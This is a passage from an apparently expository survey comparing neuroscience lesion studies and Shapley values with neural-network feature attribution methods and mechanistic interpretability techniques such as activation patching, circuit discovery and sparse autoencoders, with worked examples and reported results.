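Here Sᵢ(R) is the set of parts that come before i in the order R. Two interchangeable parts receive equal values, and a part that never makes a difference receives zero. Within one order, the differences add up to the intact system's score minus the completely lesioned system's score. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) defines the completely lesioned system's score as zero, so the values of all the parts sum to the intact system's score.

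All but the smallest systems have too many orders to try, so researchers sample orders at random. For each order, they start with every part lesioned, restore the parts one by one, and credit each part with the change in the score when it is restored. A part's estimated Shapley value is the average of its credits across the sampled orders.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared Shapley values with single lesions. They evolved a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections to play Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Its score fell to 175 when it received noise in place of the game, so it had learned something. They silenced each neuron and cut each connection in turn for the single lesions, and sampled 1,000 orders for the Shapley values.

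In the single-lesion tests, silencing neuron 0 did little harm, although it removed all 11 of the neuron's connections. Yet cutting just one of those connections, from neuron 0 back to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network. With multiple lesions, neuron 0 ranked first among the neurons and its self-connection ranked first among the connections. A connection into neuron 0 from input −4, which had appeared unimportant in the single-lesion tests, received a large negative value. The values sum to 337, so a part with a value of 80 would account for nearly a quarter of the network's score.

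The wiring explains these results. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input −4 excites it, and its self-connection inhibits it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player freezes. Cutting the connection from input −4 as well removes the excitation, and the network plays normally again. Silencing the whole neuron cuts both connections, so it causes no problem.

A simplified calculation shows how the Shapley value picks this up. Count normal play as 1 and freezing as 0, and leave the rest of the network intact:

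| Intact connections | Score |
|---|---|
| Self-connection and input | 1 |
| Input only | 0 |
| Self-connection only | 1 |
| Neither | 1 |

If the researcher restores the self-connection before the input, the score stays at 1 throughout. In the other order, the input lowers the score to 0 and the self-connection brings it back to 1. Averaged over the two orders, the self-connection changes the score by +½ and the input by −½. Lesioning only the input leaves the score at 1, so that test doesn't show that the input can lower the score.

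Such an average hides how parts work together, as the earlier example of two attention heads showed. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore calculate an interaction between pairs of parts. They treat the pair as a single part, find its Shapley value, and subtract the value each member has while the other is lesioned. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 (redundancy) if either head is enough, and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 (synergy) if the network needs both. The self-connection and the input from −4 had the strongest synergy of any pair of connections in the network.

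Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave biased results. This is convincing for the connections, because the wiring independently explains their values. The top rank of neuron 0 is more debatable. Silencing it alone does little, so its high value must come from networks in which other neurons were silent too. A single lesion better shows how much the intact network depends on the neuron. The Shapley value is a broader measure of the neuron's contribution across many damaged networks, most of which would never occur in normal use. Fakhar and Hilgetag also caution that the value shows only which parts to study more closely, not what they compute.

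In living systems, researchers can't test most combinations, so they may have to predict the missing results. Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed a study of how a small worm finds food by following chemicals. The original researchers had destroyed eight pairs of sensory neurons in 31 of the 256 possible combinations. A statistical model trained on these results explained 65% to 80% of the variance in held-out experiments and predicted the results for the other 225 combinations. The ASE pair was the most important for every chemical, as the original study had found. The ASH pair had a negative value, meaning that worms would on average follow the chemicals better without it. This fits later experiments showing that ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals.

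A few well-chosen combinations of lesions can also settle a specific question that single lesions could not. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice that had to remember a planned movement. Neurons in both hemispheres of the motor cortex stay active during the wait. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the wait ended. Each side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

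### Lesions that mislead

The restored game in Space Invaders has a counterpart in animals. In 1966, James Sprague removed a large area at the back of the cortex on one side of a cat's brain, and the cat could no longer respond to objects on the opposite side of its visual field. *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* recounts that Sprague then removed the superior colliculus on the undamaged side, and the cat's vision partly recovered. *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* describes a rare human case in which a patient with damage to the right parietal lobe neglected everything on the left until a second injury, in the left frontal lobe, reversed the problem.

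The leading explanation is that the two sides of the brain inhibit each other. After the first lesion, the intact side suppresses what remains of the damaged side, and the second lesion ends the suppression. *A frontal transcallosal inhibition loop mediates interhemispheric balance in visuospatial processing* supports this explanation in rodents. Silencing a frontal region on one side biased the animals' choices, and silencing it on both sides removed the bias. A researcher who saw only the effect of the first lesion would have concluded that the region was necessary for unbiased choices, when the cause was an imbalance between the two sides.

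A lesion can also mislead by disturbing regions far from the target. When researchers temporarily silence a certain region of a zebra finch's forebrain, the bird's song breaks down at once. If they destroy the same region, the song soon recovers. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* attributes the sudden deficit to an indirect effect on another area that receives signals from the silenced region, and the recovery to that area adjusting its own activity. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi told The Scientist, in *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, that researchers might have suspected such distant effects, but nobody had shown them so explicitly.

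Permanent lesions are not necessarily more reliable, since recovery may also mean that another region has taken over the work. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) observed such compensation in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*. They silenced an area of the parietal cortex on one side of the brain in four monkeys, which had to judge the direction of moving dots or the order of two flashes. At first, the monkeys chose the target on the opposite side less often than before. This bias had almost disappeared by the 500th trial, although the neurons were still silent. The researchers conclude that an area can contribute to a decision without being necessary for it. Averaging over the whole session could have hidden the effect, and they think that compensation may help to explain why two earlier studies found little or no effect.

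An artificial network with fixed weights can't relearn a task between trials, so slow recovery of this kind is not a concern, but the other problems remain. In the Space Invaders network, which also had fixed weights, a second lesion restored play. Language models also show self-repair within a single run.

### The dispute over "necessary and sufficient"

Biologists often describe a gene or a group of neurons as "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour. In 2018, Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara objected that the phrase misuses a term from formal logic and that the thinking behind it is often mistaken. They proposed replacing it with "indispensable and inducing" in most cases, according to a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, *The phrase “necessary and sufficient”* (2018).

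When biologists call a gene "necessary and sufficient" for a process, they are summarizing two experimental results, according to Anderson and Sternberg (2019) in *A myopic view of “necessity and sufficiency”*: removing the gene's function prevents the process, and adding or increasing it triggers the process. No experiment on a gene establishes a logical equivalence, like the one between being a square and being a polygon with four equal sides and four equal angles, but Anderson and Sternberg reply that biologists never meant to claim one. They accept that the phrase is ambiguous for groups of neurons, since some members may be responsible for one result and different members for the other. They suggest saying that the neurons are necessary and sufficient "as a population".

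Anderson and Sternberg also distinguish necessary parts that control a process from those that merely permit it. A car needs fuel to run, but adding fuel to a half-full tank doesn't make it go faster, while pressing the accelerator does. Removing either the fuel or the accelerator stops the car, so distinguishing their roles requires an experiment that increases something instead of removing it.

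Grace Lindsay makes a deeper criticism in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*, which is that such claims depend on conditions researchers almost never fully know. Activating a structure in a mouse's brainstem may be enough to make the mouse cry out, but only if it has working lungs and vocal cords and the circuits in between are in a suitable state. A slightly different experiment may therefore give a different answer, and Lindsay would rather see researchers study the conditions than argue over whether to call a structure necessary or sufficient.

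Anderson and Sternberg are right that specialists can use the shorthand among themselves without harm. It causes problems when researchers compare traditions, because the traditions use "sufficient" for different tests. Biologists activate a part and leave the rest of the organism intact. The sufficiency test for circuits is much more demanding because it ablates everything outside the circuit. The brainstem structure would pass the biologists' test but fail the circuit test. Denoising, which inserts one head's plural value into a run on a singular sentence, is closer to the biologists' test, so passing it doesn't show that the head could produce the behaviour with the rest of the network ablated.

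## Feature attribution

In the simplest attribution method, the researcher removes a word or a patch of pixels from the input and measures how the output changes, much as a neuroscientist silences a neuron in a lesion study. Other methods estimate a feature's influence from the slope of the output with respect to that feature, from a simplified copy of the network or from the network's internal layers. In the formulas below, f(x) is the output to explain, such as the log probability of "are", and x₁, x₂, … are the input features.

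### Removing features

Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with a neutral value, such as a grey patch or a blank token, and gives it the score

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

Like single lesions, occlusion misses features that can substitute for each other, such as the two plural words in "These keys".

LIME removes many features at once. The researcher makes copies of the input with random features missing, runs the network on each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the features present:

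g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit, and a penalty keeps the model simple. The coefficients w₁ to wₙ are the scores. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same input can produce different scores. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) lists several variants of LIME meant to fix this.

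SHAP uses Shapley values, with input features in place of brain regions or neurons. An exact calculation is generally infeasible for more than about 20 features, according to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. A faster version, KernelSHAP, fits the same kind of linear model as LIME but gives a copy with k of the n features present the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

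where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The model must also match the network exactly on the full input and on the empty one. With a copy for every subset of the features, this fit returns the exact Shapley values, and with a sample of copies it returns an estimate.

SHAP also needs a rule for filling in missing features. The usual version draws their values from other examples without regard to the remaining features, so it can produce inputs that would never occur, such as a one-room flat with four bathrooms. A conditional version avoids this by drawing only values that fit the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only if the features are independent. But the conditional version can give a high score to a feature the network ignores if that feature is correlated with one the network uses. The usual version is therefore better for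 explaining a network, although some of its scores come from unrealistic inputs.

### Following the gradient

The gradient measures how steeply the output changes with each feature:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the researcher takes the gradient with respect to each number and combines the results into one score per word. Two common variants are SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added, and gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient for each feature by the feature's value.

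A feature can matter even where the slope is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give a simple example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017):

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, a small change in x has no effect, so the gradient is 0. But x is the function's only input, and setting it to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

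Integrated gradients, which the same paper introduced, solves it by adding up the slopes on a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the line passes through the points 2α. The slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by 2, the distance from the baseline, gives a score of 1.

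This score equals f(2) − f(0). Adding up a function's slopes along a path always gives its total change, so the scores of all the features sum to f(x) − f(x′). Attribution researchers call this property completeness, a word that circuit researchers use for something else. Sarpong and Commey report that approximating the integral typically takes 20 to 300 steps along the line.

The baseline determines what the scores explain. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), each feature scores ½. From (1, 0), x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1, because only x₂ differs from the baseline. Both sets of scores are correct, but they explain changes from different baselines. An all-black baseline, which is common for images, gives every black pixel a score of 0 even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

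In the verb example, a baseline of blank tokens shows how each word contributes to the choice of "are". With a baseline of "The key to the cabinet", the method attributes the entire difference between the two outputs to "keys", since every other word is the same.

### Working back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output f(x) and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron j divides its share, Rⱼ, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum:

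Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The scores add up to the same total in every layer. A common variant adds a small constant to the denominator, because dividing by a sum near zero would make the scores very large.

Since the rule follows the network's wiring, two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* compares these two:

max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

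max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The two networks have equal outputs for every input, and both output 1 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. The last neuron of the upper network receives 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so the rule divides the output into scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In the lower network, the last neuron receives 2 and −1, so the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

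The paper treats this as a fault in relevance propagation, and it is one if the scores are meant to explain how the output depends on the input. It's less clearly a fault in a study of mechanisms, since the two networks reach the result by different steps, though the scores don't show what those steps are.

Class activation maps highlight the regions of an image that support a classification. Grad-CAM, a widely used method for producing them, uses a late layer whose neurons form several grids, each of which detects one kind of pattern across the image. The researcher averages the gradient of the class's score over each grid to get the grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image. The map is coarse because a grid has far fewer cells than the image has pixels. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated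 Gradient-based Localization* (2022) points out that Grad-CAM, like the plain gradient, can fail under saturation.

### Eight methods, one procedure

Most of these methods have more in common than their descriptions suggest. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight of them fit a linear model g to the network f near one input x₀. Each method chooses the g that minimises

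E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

where ξ is a random change to the input and ℓ is the loss, a measure of the gap between the two models. The methods differ only in the changes they consider, which form the neighbourhood, and in whether the loss compares outputs or gradients.

| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Input plus vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus noise of a chosen size | Gradients |
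| C-LIME (LIME with noise) | Input plus noise of a chosen size | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | Input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | Random features removed, near copies weighted more | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random features removed, Shapley weights | Outputs |

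Grad-CAM does not fit this scheme. Relevance propagation is not among the eight either, although Sarpong and Commey note that one version of it is the same as gradient × input in certain simple networks.

The table shows why the methods disagree. Even for a linear network, they can rank features in opposite orders. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 5), the gradient and SmoothGrad return the slopes, 2 and 1, and rank x₁ higher. With a baseline of zero, occlusion, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients return each slope times the feature's value, 2 and 5, and rank x₂ higher. The slope is the effect of increasing a feature by one unit, and the product is the effect of removing it.

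Networks that combine features give the methods more to disagree about. Consider two small functions at the point (1, 1), where both have the output 1. In 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), either feature is enough to produce this output. In max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), both are necessary. If 0 stands for a missing feature, each feature gets the following score:

| Method | Either feature is enough | Both are necessary |
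|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or gradient × input | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| LIME (without the penalty) | 0 to ½, depending on the weights | ½ to 1, depending on the weights |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ |
| SHAP | ½ | ½ |

The methods treat the interaction between the features differently. As with the two attention heads, the interaction is −1 if either feature is enough and +1 if both are necessary. Occlusion adds the whole interaction to each feature's individual effect, and SHAP adds half. An occlusion score below the SHAP score therefore suggests that the features are redundant, and one above it suggests that they work together. Deng and colleagues report that 14 methods, including Grad-CAM and several forms of relevance propagation, amount to different rules for dividing up individual and joint effects.

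Han and colleagues also prove that no method is best everywhere. If a linear explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least as large as that of the best linear model for all inputs. They demonstrated the problem with a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. They changed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely affect the prediction. Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when these features were replaced with zeros, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added instead. The kind of change used in a comparison therefore largely determines which methods do best.

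### How much the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* measured disagreement in six ways. Four compare the top k features of two explanations. The first counts the features they share, and the other three count only shared features that also have the same rank, the same sign or both. The last two measures compare whole rankings, one by their correlation and the other by the fraction of feature pairs they put in the same order.

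For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For a network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with gradient × input, but the two groups strongly disagreed. They differ in the same way as the methods in the linear example, where some give slopes and others give slopes times values.

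On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The choice of features can therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

Some of the agreement is due to chance. The data on defendants has only seven features, and the study compared each method's top five. Two lists of five picked at random from seven share 71% of their features on average, so a high overlap on this data is weak evidence that two methods agree.

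Explanations can also differ because the models being explained differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models whose predictions agreed and found that in 35.4% of pairs, the two models' attributions had a rank correlation below 0.5. Comparisons of explanation methods should therefore use the same trained network for every method, not separately trained copies with similar accuracy.

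### The impossibility results

Suppose that a feature has the value 2, the baseline is 0 and integrated gradients gives a score of 1. Three quite different functions fit this result:

| Function | Effect of raising x slightly above 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | None |
| x/2 | Output rises |
| x up to 1.5, then 3 − x | Output falls |

Each function is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces the score to be 1. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether raising x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

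In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turn this into a general theorem about methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

The theorem needs two further assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the region of interest. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks usually satisfy the second assumption.

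Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score. A test that relies on the score alone then satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity is the probability of reporting no effect when there is none. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Random guessing achieves the same trade-off between the two.

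The theorem rules out some common uses of attribution. A positive score doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature will increase the output, so a rejected loan applicant can't rely on it to decide what to change. A score of zero doesn't guarantee that the network ignores a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made this second inference, concluding that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment.

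Real networks may behave better than the worst case in a theorem, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell which direction to change a feature in and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing, though the tests covered single pixels, which rarely matter much on their own.

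The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to small enough changes, though how small depends on the function. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for other inputs. A gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function's slope might change sharply right next to the input. It becomes informative if the gradient's size and rate of change are limited. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if their depth is limited. These results are a reason to report how stable the gradient is around the input, along with the gradient itself.

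### Asking the network directly

These theorems limit what people can infer from scores, not what they can learn by running the network. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, a researcher can try random values of the feature in the relevant range and check whether the output ever changes by more than a threshold ε. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this test never reports an effect for a feature that has none. After m runs, it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

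1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ᵐ

where δ is the size of the range and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs are enough for 92%.

The guarantee requires a known limit on the slope, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. Attribution can help by suggesting which features to test. Answering a specific question, such as whether changing "keys" to "key" makes the network write "is", takes only one more run, and no impossibility theorem rules it out.

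### What to score

Researchers can evaluate any of these methods on its feature ranking or its top k features. The sizes of the attribution scores are harder to compare across methods. In *The Disagreement Problem*, 24 of the 25 practitioners interviewed said that these sizes are not directly comparable because each method calculates them differently.

The sizes of attribution scores can still be tested as predictions. A gradient predicts that a small change in a feature will change the output by the gradient times that change. Occlusion, SHAP and LIME scores predict how much the output will fall when features are removed. Integrated gradients also predict this if the baseline represents removal. Grad-CAM scores can't be tested this way because the method discards negative values and has no fixed scale.

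The tests should remove features both singly and in groups, because using only one kind of removal can favour one method. In the example where either feature is enough, occlusion correctly predicts that removing one has no effect, but wrongly predicts the same for removing both. SHAP correctly predicts that removing both lowers the output by 1, but wrongly predicts that removing one lowers it by ½.

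Even an attribution that passes all these tests covers only one input and leaves out the steps between input and output. Finding those steps requires intervening inside the network.

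## Mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability swap in a part's activation from a different input more often than they lesion the part. Most of their methods make many such swaps, estimate the effects of swaps with little computation, or use swaps to search for a circuit.

### Activation patching

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose two inputs that differ only in the information of interest, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet".
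2. Run the network on the singular sentence and store the activation of every part.
3. Run the network on the plural sentence, but overwrite one part's activation with the stored one and let the later layers recompute.
4. Measure how far the metric moves from its value in an untouched run on the plural sentence.

If the part's activation is a on the plural sentence and a + δ on the singular one, its effect is

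Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

where M is the metric as a function of this one activation. Repeating the last two steps for every part gives a map of effects. In the verb example, the early layers should show large effects at the word "keys" and the late layers at the last word, with a few attention heads that carry the information from one to the other.

Each effect includes any changes the swap causes in later parts of the model, so a head can score highly merely because a later head depends on it. Path patching separates the routes through those later parts by passing the swapped value to a few chosen ones and the original value to all the others.

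Patching requires running the model once per part for each pair of inputs. This is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. It is very slow for that model's roughly 32,000 connections, and infeasible for the 3.88 million in CodeLlama-13B, a larger model for writing code.

### Estimating the effects with gradients

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. One backward pass gives the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation, and multiplying each gradient by the corresponding change gives

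Δ ≈ ∇M · δ

The estimate assumes that the slope at a stays the same up to a + δ. Suppose M(a) = a³ and the swap moves a from 1 to 2. The true effect is 8 − 1 = 7, but the slope at 1 is 3, so the estimate is 3.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate by adding a term for how the slope changes:

Δ ≈ ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The Hessian H contains the second derivatives of the metric. It is far too large to compute in full, but its product with δ takes only one more backward pass. In the example, the second derivative at 1 is 6, so the correction adds 3 and the estimate rises to 6. Splitting the swap into two equal steps and correcting each gives 6.75. In general, the bound on the remaining error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps.

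Zhang and Wang show that most of the error comes from the layers after a component. Earlier remedies addressed sources inside the component, such as the curvature of a neuron's activation function. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the neuron's curvature alone produced errors above 750%.

They measured the average error on the five parts with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. One task was to complete a sentence by choosing the correct one of two names, and another was to recall a fact.

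| Network and task | Attribution patching | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

The correction works very well on some tasks but not on others. In Pythia, the swap was so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, even five steps left an error of about 41%, so these estimates need to be checked by patching the most important parts directly.

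The ratio of the correction to the first estimate can serve as a warning. In Pythia, flagging parts with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. One attention head in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by its true effect on the names task but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Without the correction, a circuit of the top 20 heads would have left it out.

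### A circuit found by hand

The names task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced the best-known circuit in a language model. One example sentence begins by saying that Mary and John visited a shop, and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small usually completes it with "Mary", the indirect object. In 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, it gave the indirect object a higher probability than the other name. The two names' log probabilities differed by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to the indirect object being about 35 times as likely.

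Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, with replacement activations from sentences containing three unrelated names. They first looked for heads that affect the output directly, and three stood out. These "name movers" attend from the end of the sentence to earlier names and copy them. To test the copying, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

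Next they asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". By patching the inputs that determine where the name movers attend, they found four more heads that reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. Those four depend on heads that detect the repetition. Some of these attend from the second "John" to the first, and others attend to the word just after the first. The circuit follows a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

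Unexpectedly, two heads push against the right answer, and ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference (the gap of 3.56) by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, bringing it to 26 heads. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

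Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a new failure. If the network relies on repetition to rule out John, repeating Mary should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%. With a sentence about John instead, it was 0.4%. This is better evidence for the algorithm than the 87%, because the researchers had not used such sentences to find the circuit. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

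They also reported gaps in their explanation. They left the MLPs intact throughout, but the network can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. Through a search, they also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full network very differently, so the circuit was incomplete.

### Pruning connections and learning masks

Tracing a circuit this way takes a great deal of skilled work, most of it in the patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automates that stage with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts from the whole network and removes connections one at a time:

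1. Visit the parts in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each part, replace the value that arrives through one connection with its value on the corrupted input.
3. Measure how much further the output distribution has moved from the full network's.
4. If it has moved by less than a threshold τ, remove the connection for good. Otherwise, restore it.

In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

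Each removal is final, so the order matters. In the network with two interchangeable heads, ACDC removes the first one it visits, because the second is enough, and then has to keep the second. Its output doesn't show that the choice was arbitrary.

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, introduced, considers all the connections together. Each connection gets a mask z between 0 and 1 and passes on the mixture

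z · (value on the original input) + (1 − z) · (value on the corrupted input)

The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks. The training objective rewards matching the full network's output and penalises keeping many connections. After training, the researcher rounds each mask to 0 or 1. On a version of the names task with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found circuits that had 2.65 times fewer connections than the next-best method's and matched the network just as closely.

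It also scales to CodeLlama-13B. Bhaskar and colleagues had this model evaluate logical expressions, either from an instruction or from worked examples. For each format, they found a circuit with less than 0.04% of the model's connections, or roughly 1,500. The smaller circuit shared 62.7% of its connections with the other, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both formats.

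### What later work found in GPT-2 small

The 26-head circuit accounts for the network's correct answers but not for most of its errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the circuit separately on the two. With average values as replacements, it agreed with 99.5% of the correct answers and only 15.2% of the errors. Since there are only two possible names, the circuit gave the right answer on most of the sentences that the network got wrong. Circuits from ACDC and Edge Pruning had the same weakness.

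Errors are often near-ties, so any small disturbance could change the answer, but the gap remained when the researchers compared errors with equally close correct answers. They then restored 63 of the missing combinations of head and position. On new sentences, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. The original circuit had therefore left out computations that matter, but the omission barely affected average scores because the network makes so few errors.

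The task may also have more than one circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained masks with an added penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. They found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. ACDC's results also varied with the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. Across runs that differed only in this order, 174 connections appeared in every circuit and 608 in at least one.

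They even found a circuit of three connections that was right 86.7% of the time. The connections run from the input to the first MLP, from the MLP to the content that one attention head copies, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this head is one of two that push against the right answer. With no information about where to attend, the head probably attends equally to every word, so it suppresses the repeated name more than the name that appears once. If so, the circuit gets the right answer differently from the intact network.

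Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid mechanisms for a task. Their results show that many small circuits can pass their test, but the test is lenient, because a circuit only has to score the right name above the wrong one. When they ran Edge Pruning with that objective, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the network's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%, so the stricter test ruled out many of the alternatives, though not all of them.

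Some of the variety may come from treating different tasks as one. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence. The circuits formed clear clusters, which depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on the wording in Pythia 160M. Heads received different signals in different clusters. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues excluded the three connections from their search, they found no good circuit for the mixed sentences but found good ones for each name order separately. A comparison of methods should therefore report results by sentence type as well as overall.

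### Learned features and circuit tracing

All these circuits consist of parts that the network's designers defined, which may not be the units the network computes with. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) argues that neurons, heads and layers are all poor units, because single neurons and heads have mixed roles and some representations seem to span several layers.

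A sparse autoencoder learns new units from the network's activations. It is a small network with two steps, one that turns an activation x into a longer list of features f and one that rebuilds x from them:

f = g(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₂f + b₁

The function g typically sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to make x̂ close to x while keeping most of the features at zero. With eight times as many features as numbers in x, each feature can specialise, such as in plural nouns. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it most.

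The autoencoder never reconstructs the activation perfectly, and the remainder x − x̂ has no interpretation. Circuits built from these features often include the remainder as an extra component. Barez and colleagues list further problems, such as features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that vary with the autoencoder's random initialization.

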